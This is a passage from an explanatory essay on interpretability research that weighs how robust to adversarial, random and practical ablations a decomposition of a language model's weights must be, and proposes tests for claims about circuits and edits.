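Anyone who relies on a decomposition has to decide how strong an attack it must withstand. A decomposition can pass a test that is too lenient even though its explanations of single inputs fail when combined. But if the test is too strict, an adversary can use noise to reject the short, sensible explanation researchers hoped to find. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this dilemma and say they have no "fully satisfying answer".

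### Every combination, or the ones that occur in use

A great advantage of the any-combination condition is that nobody has to guess how people will use the decomposition. If it holds, a user can delete unused parts, halve them or merge explanations in ways the original researchers never considered. The reasoning behind it is also hard to dispute, because if removing some set of "unused" parts changes the output, those parts were contributing something.

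But noise can make the condition nearly impossible to meet, as in the earlier example where at most 200 of 10,000 idle circuits could count as unused. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose considering which ablations people might realistically perform when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. A decomposition is robust enough if those ablations are unlikely to include a harmful one. Even a harmful ablation may not matter much if it affects only a few inputs.

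Let $D(x,r)$ be the divergence that an ablation $r$ causes on an input $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest divergence a user will tolerate. The two standards are then roughly

$$\text{ideal: } D(x,r)\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } x \text{ and } r, \qquad \text{practical: } \Pr\big(D(x,r)>\varepsilon\big)\le\delta,$$

where the probability covers the inputs and ablations that occur in use, and $\delta$ is the tolerable rate of failure.

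The practical standard works well for the engineer who erases biology knowledge, because her choice of parts does not depend on the noise on a recipe. It works less well for anyone who chooses ablations with an optimiser, which can find combinations that would almost never occur by chance. The search for the parts behind "her", for example, ran for 2,000 rounds and rewarded any choice that raised the word's probability. The standard therefore must cover how people choose their ablations as well as which ones they perform.

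### What people remove in practice

In their larger edits, Cao and colleagues targeted up to 50 features in a matrix's output and deleted up to ten components for each, so one edit could remove as many as 500. The components from their own method were 2.8, 1.8 and 11.1 times as precise as random ones in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B respectively, while VPD's were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 times as precise. Even the best of these edits were imprecise, since only 4.4 per cent of the total change in Qwen-3-8B's features fell on the targets. The researchers also measured changes only on tokens where a target feature was active, so the scores don't measure how the deletions affected text on which the components were supposedly idle.

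Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, split each weight matrix by concept, such as "cat" or "ship". The part for concept $i$ is

$$W_i = W\,\Sigma_i\Big(\sum_j \Sigma_j\Big)^{\dagger},$$

where $\Sigma_i$ records how strongly examples of the concept activate each direction, and $\dagger$ denotes a kind of matrix inverse. Roughly speaking, if cats account for 90 per cent of the squared activation along some direction, the cat part gets 90 per cent of the weights that read it. To erase a set of concepts, the user subtracts their parts, multiplied by an adjustable strength $\alpha$. This amounts to giving each of those parts a mask of $1-\alpha$.

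With ten concepts there are 1,023 possible sets to erase, and the method is meant to handle all of them. Kwon and colleagues tested an image classifier with ten classes by removing one class at a time. Accuracy on the removed class fell while accuracy on the other nine stayed stable. The test covers only ten of the 1,023 sets. The parts overlap, because erasing cats also removes 90 per cent of any direction that cats dominate from the other classes, and these losses could add up when a user erases several classes. Realistic use can therefore require robustness to nearly every combination, at least when the parts are whole concepts.

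Some edits apply a fixed rule instead. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* takes the change that reinforcement learning made to a model's weights, keeps the part that lies within the main directions of the original weights, and deletes the rest. The model keeps its gains in reasoning. For an edit like this, only the combination of deletions that the rule makes has to be safe.

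Other edits go beyond removal. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction so that the model would predict "o" next, as in the surprised face ":o". For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, to do the same thing. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. Those trained on ten examples had fewer near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

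Robustness to ablation could not have guaranteed that this edit was safe. A subcomponent can be active on text where it is unused. Removing its old output there should be harmless, but the edited subcomponent now writes "o" in proportion to its activation. Fine-tuning a subcomponent's strength raises a similar problem, because training may push its mask below 0 or far above 1, and the ablation tests cover only values from 0 to 1.

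All of these edits make the same removals for every input, and none was tuned to a single text. This supports using a shared mask in adversarial tests.

It is less clear that training for robustness improves edits. Dropping the ablation losses made VPD's edits less precise in the experiments described earlier. But when Cao and colleagues added random ablations to transcoder training, the precision of single-feature edits fell from 3.0 to 0.6 times that of random edits in GPT-2 small, from 4.3 to 2.6 in Gemma-2-2B and from 2.5 to 1.0 in Qwen-3-8B. They still think this kind of training could make edits safer in principle, but they don't know whether it is possible in practice to get parts that can be removed in any combination.

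### Expected behaviour under plausible replacements

Another view is that an explanation only has to hold on average. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is the source of the stricter standard that Gao and colleagues' circuits failed. It takes the activations that should be irrelevant if a hypothesis is right and replaces them with random ones from other inputs. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues judge the result by the expected quality of the output.

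There is a good case for this. The replacements are values from the network's runs on real inputs and aren't chosen to do damage, so noise mostly cancels. Sampling also supports statistical guarantees, unlike adversarial search. Most explanations are also meant to describe typical behaviour.

The average-case view is also close to the practical standard. Because divergence is never negative, an average of at most $\varepsilon\delta$ guarantees that no more than a fraction $\delta$ of cases exceed $\varepsilon$. For example, if the average is 0.001 nats, at most 1 per cent of cases can exceed 0.1 nats. This guarantee applies in practice only if the test draws inputs and ablations as they arise in use, so much of the disagreement is about which ablations to average over.

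Averages are less reliable when positive and negative errors can cancel. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness by averaging a performance score over inputs before comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the model scores 2 on each of two prompts, and 0 on both when everything is ablated. A circuit that scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other would get a perfect faithfulness of 1, although it doesn't match the model on either. Measuring the divergence on each prompt before averaging would reveal the errors.

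That still doesn't help if the random replacements almost never include the harmful ones. The six-part princess circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.969 under random masks and almost zero under attack. An average over random masks would be adequate for a user who removes parts at random, but few people do that.

### Networks in states they never enter

An obvious objection to adversarial ablation is that it puts the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. The later layers receive activations they were never trained to handle, so their failure may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

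The closing-bracket example provides some support for this. Removing one attention output subcomponent in the fourth layer essentially destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations and does nothing sophisticated. If so, a researcher who inferred from the damage that it identifies brackets would be wrong.

But the objection is weaker against a test of whether parts are unused, because removing parts that do nothing would not disturb anything the later layers use. The abnormal state is evidence that the parts contributed something, though each contribution may have been tiny.

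Editing provides a second reply, because an edited model runs in its altered state on every input. An engineer who removes biology knowledge needs to know how the remaining network behaves, even though the original network never entered this state.

Combining explanations also creates networks that never occur naturally. For example, the princess and prince circuits have 215 parts between them, and no ordinary text makes the model run on exactly those parts. Yet if both explanations are right and can be merged, the combined network should still predict "her" after the princess and "his" after the prince.

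The objection is strongest when an adversary tunes its mask to one input. The resulting state does not occur in normal operation, and neither an editor nor someone merging explanations is likely to produce it. Applying the mask to new inputs, as proposed earlier, helps address the objection, because if the damage persists, someone could cause it by accident.

### Degrees of use

The dilemma comes partly from having to call every part of the network either used or unused. Idle circuits in superposition are slightly involved in the output, so a description that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues think a shorter description is usually worth the loss of faithfulness.

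They suggest replacing the yes-or-no judgement with a cut-off scale. A trained predictor would estimate, for each part on each input, how much error a user must tolerate to leave that part out. Users could choose a high tolerance to get a short description, or zero to recover the model's full performance. Geiger (2025) includes a formal account of "graded faithfulness" in a broader theory of when a simple causal model describes a complicated one.

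Suppose an output has 10 contributions of size 1, 100 of size 0.1, 1,000 of size 0.01 and 10,000 of size 0.001, all with random signs. The user keeps every part whose contribution is larger than a chosen size.

| Parts kept | Typical error if all the others go | Error if an adversary chooses which others go |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 15 |
| 110 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 1,110 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 11,110 | 0 | 0 |

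The best place to stop depends on how much the user minds a longer description. If each part costs $\lambda$, the user minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{number of parts}.$$

With a penalty of 0.001 per part, the lowest total is 0.44 for the typical error, with 110 parts, and about 6.1 for the adversarial error, with 1,110 parts. A graded scale lets users see how each choice affects the number of parts and the total, but they still have to decide which kind of error matters.

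In this example, a part's size is enough to rank it. Real parts can interact, so ranking them one by one is unsafe. For example, the two backups from earlier would both fall below any cut-off, even though the network needs one of them. The predictor would have to be trained on removals of whole sets, and each set it keeps would have to pass its own ablation test.

VPD's fractional causal importances are a poor substitute for such a scale. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 hardly changes the model's loss, so adjusting it offers few intermediate choices and cannot restore the original performance. A higher cut-off can still make the parts easier to interpret. When Cao and colleagues ignored importances up to 0.1, VPD's score on the intruder test rose from 37 to 53 per cent in GPT-2 small, but by only 2 points in Gemma-2-2B and 4 in Qwen-3-8B.

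### Four claims and how to test them

How much robustness to require depends on the claim. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the effect of a small set of parts, the rejection of a hypothesis, and the reuse of a result in other settings as separate claims. The procedure below combines the arguments and experiments discussed so far, but none of these researchers has published it as a standard.

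| Claim | Ablations to search | Inputs | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| This part can be deleted | The part alone, wholly and partly, then with other planned deletions | Texts where the part is supposedly unused | Everything else stays |
| This circuit suffices | Everything outside the circuit together | New prompts of the same kind | A few named replacement rules |
| This circuit is the whole account | Any of the excluded parts, by any amount | Many prompts of the same kind | One mask for all prompts |
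| These local accounts combine | Sets of parts that other inputs need | Every input with an account | Whole sets only |

A test of a single deletion should search for inputs on which the deletion does harm. It doesn't need to search over masks, because the editor has already chosen what to remove. For the biology edit, the search should cover recipes, contracts and code, as well as borderline subjects such as kitchen hygiene, where an average over ordinary text could hide a failure.

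If the editor may delete several parts, testing single deletions is not enough. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports medians over eight models for the task about Mary and John. Cutting all the connections in a circuit reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Yet only 15 per cent of the circuit's connections mattered individually. When the number of possible deletions is small, as with Kwon and colleagues' ten classes, a tester can try every set. When it is large, an adversary can choose the sets, provided it uses the same set for all inputs.

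The claim that a circuit suffices is much weaker, since it means only that the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. Testing it needs no adversary, but the result can depend on what replaces the excluded activations. *Circuit Condensation* replaces them with activations from an altered prompt. When the test used average activations instead, two of the circuits for naming a function's next parameter scored 0.00, while one from another model still scored 0.92. The tester should therefore state the replacement rules under which a circuit suffices, and should compare the circuit's output with the model's own so that an excessively high score counts as an error.

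A sufficient circuit should also beat a fair control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This is a weak test for a circuit that an optimiser has selected from an enormous number of candidates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses a stricter control, which repeats the whole selection procedure after swapping the labels within pairs of examples. If the search does nearly as well with swapped labels, its success on the real task is little evidence for the circuit it found.

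Claiming that a circuit is the whole account implies that nothing outside it matters, so the claim needs the full adversarial search. The adversary may remove any of the excluded parts, including the leftover terms, but must use one mask for all the prompts. There should be at least as many independent prompts as excluded parts. The adversary can then use noise to cause at most twice the shift of joint ablation, by the earlier noise calculation. If there are too few prompts, the tester can make the adversary remove parts in groups. The tester should also try several random starts and keep lengthening the search until the damage to new prompts stops growing.

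To test the claim that local accounts combine, the adversary adds whole sets of parts to the set that explains a given input. It should add one set, then two, five, twenty and so on, choosing the sets that do the most damage. Researchers should plot divergence against the number of accounts combined. Low divergence is informative only while the union is small, since a union of nearly all the parts is almost the original model.

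Every adversarial result should come with three measurements: the divergence at several attack lengths, the divergence when the same mask is applied to new inputs, and the share of those inputs on which the divergence exceeds a preset limit. Joint ablation again gives the baseline for the new inputs. Divergence far above this baseline suggests either a fault that recurs across inputs or noise that is similar across them.

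Two invented decompositions illustrate how to read the numbers.

| Measurement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ablation, new texts (nats) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attack of 20 steps, attacked texts (nats) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack of 320 steps, attacked texts (nats) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mask from the 320-step attack, new texts (nats) | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| New texts above 1 nat | 4% | 70% |

A and B would look identical in a table of divergence against attack steps. But the attack on A has mostly fitted noise, so an editor who chooses parts by subject can probably use A safely if failures on 4 per cent of texts are acceptable, which they might not be for drug doses. B fails on most new texts, so its supposedly unused parts cannot be removed freely. Explanations based on B might still combine, since the harmful mask may not correspond to any union of accounts, but that would need a separate test.

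For the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues report the divergence at five attack lengths. They don't report how the masks perform on new texts or what share of texts the masks affect, so it is unclear whether their decomposition is more like A or B.
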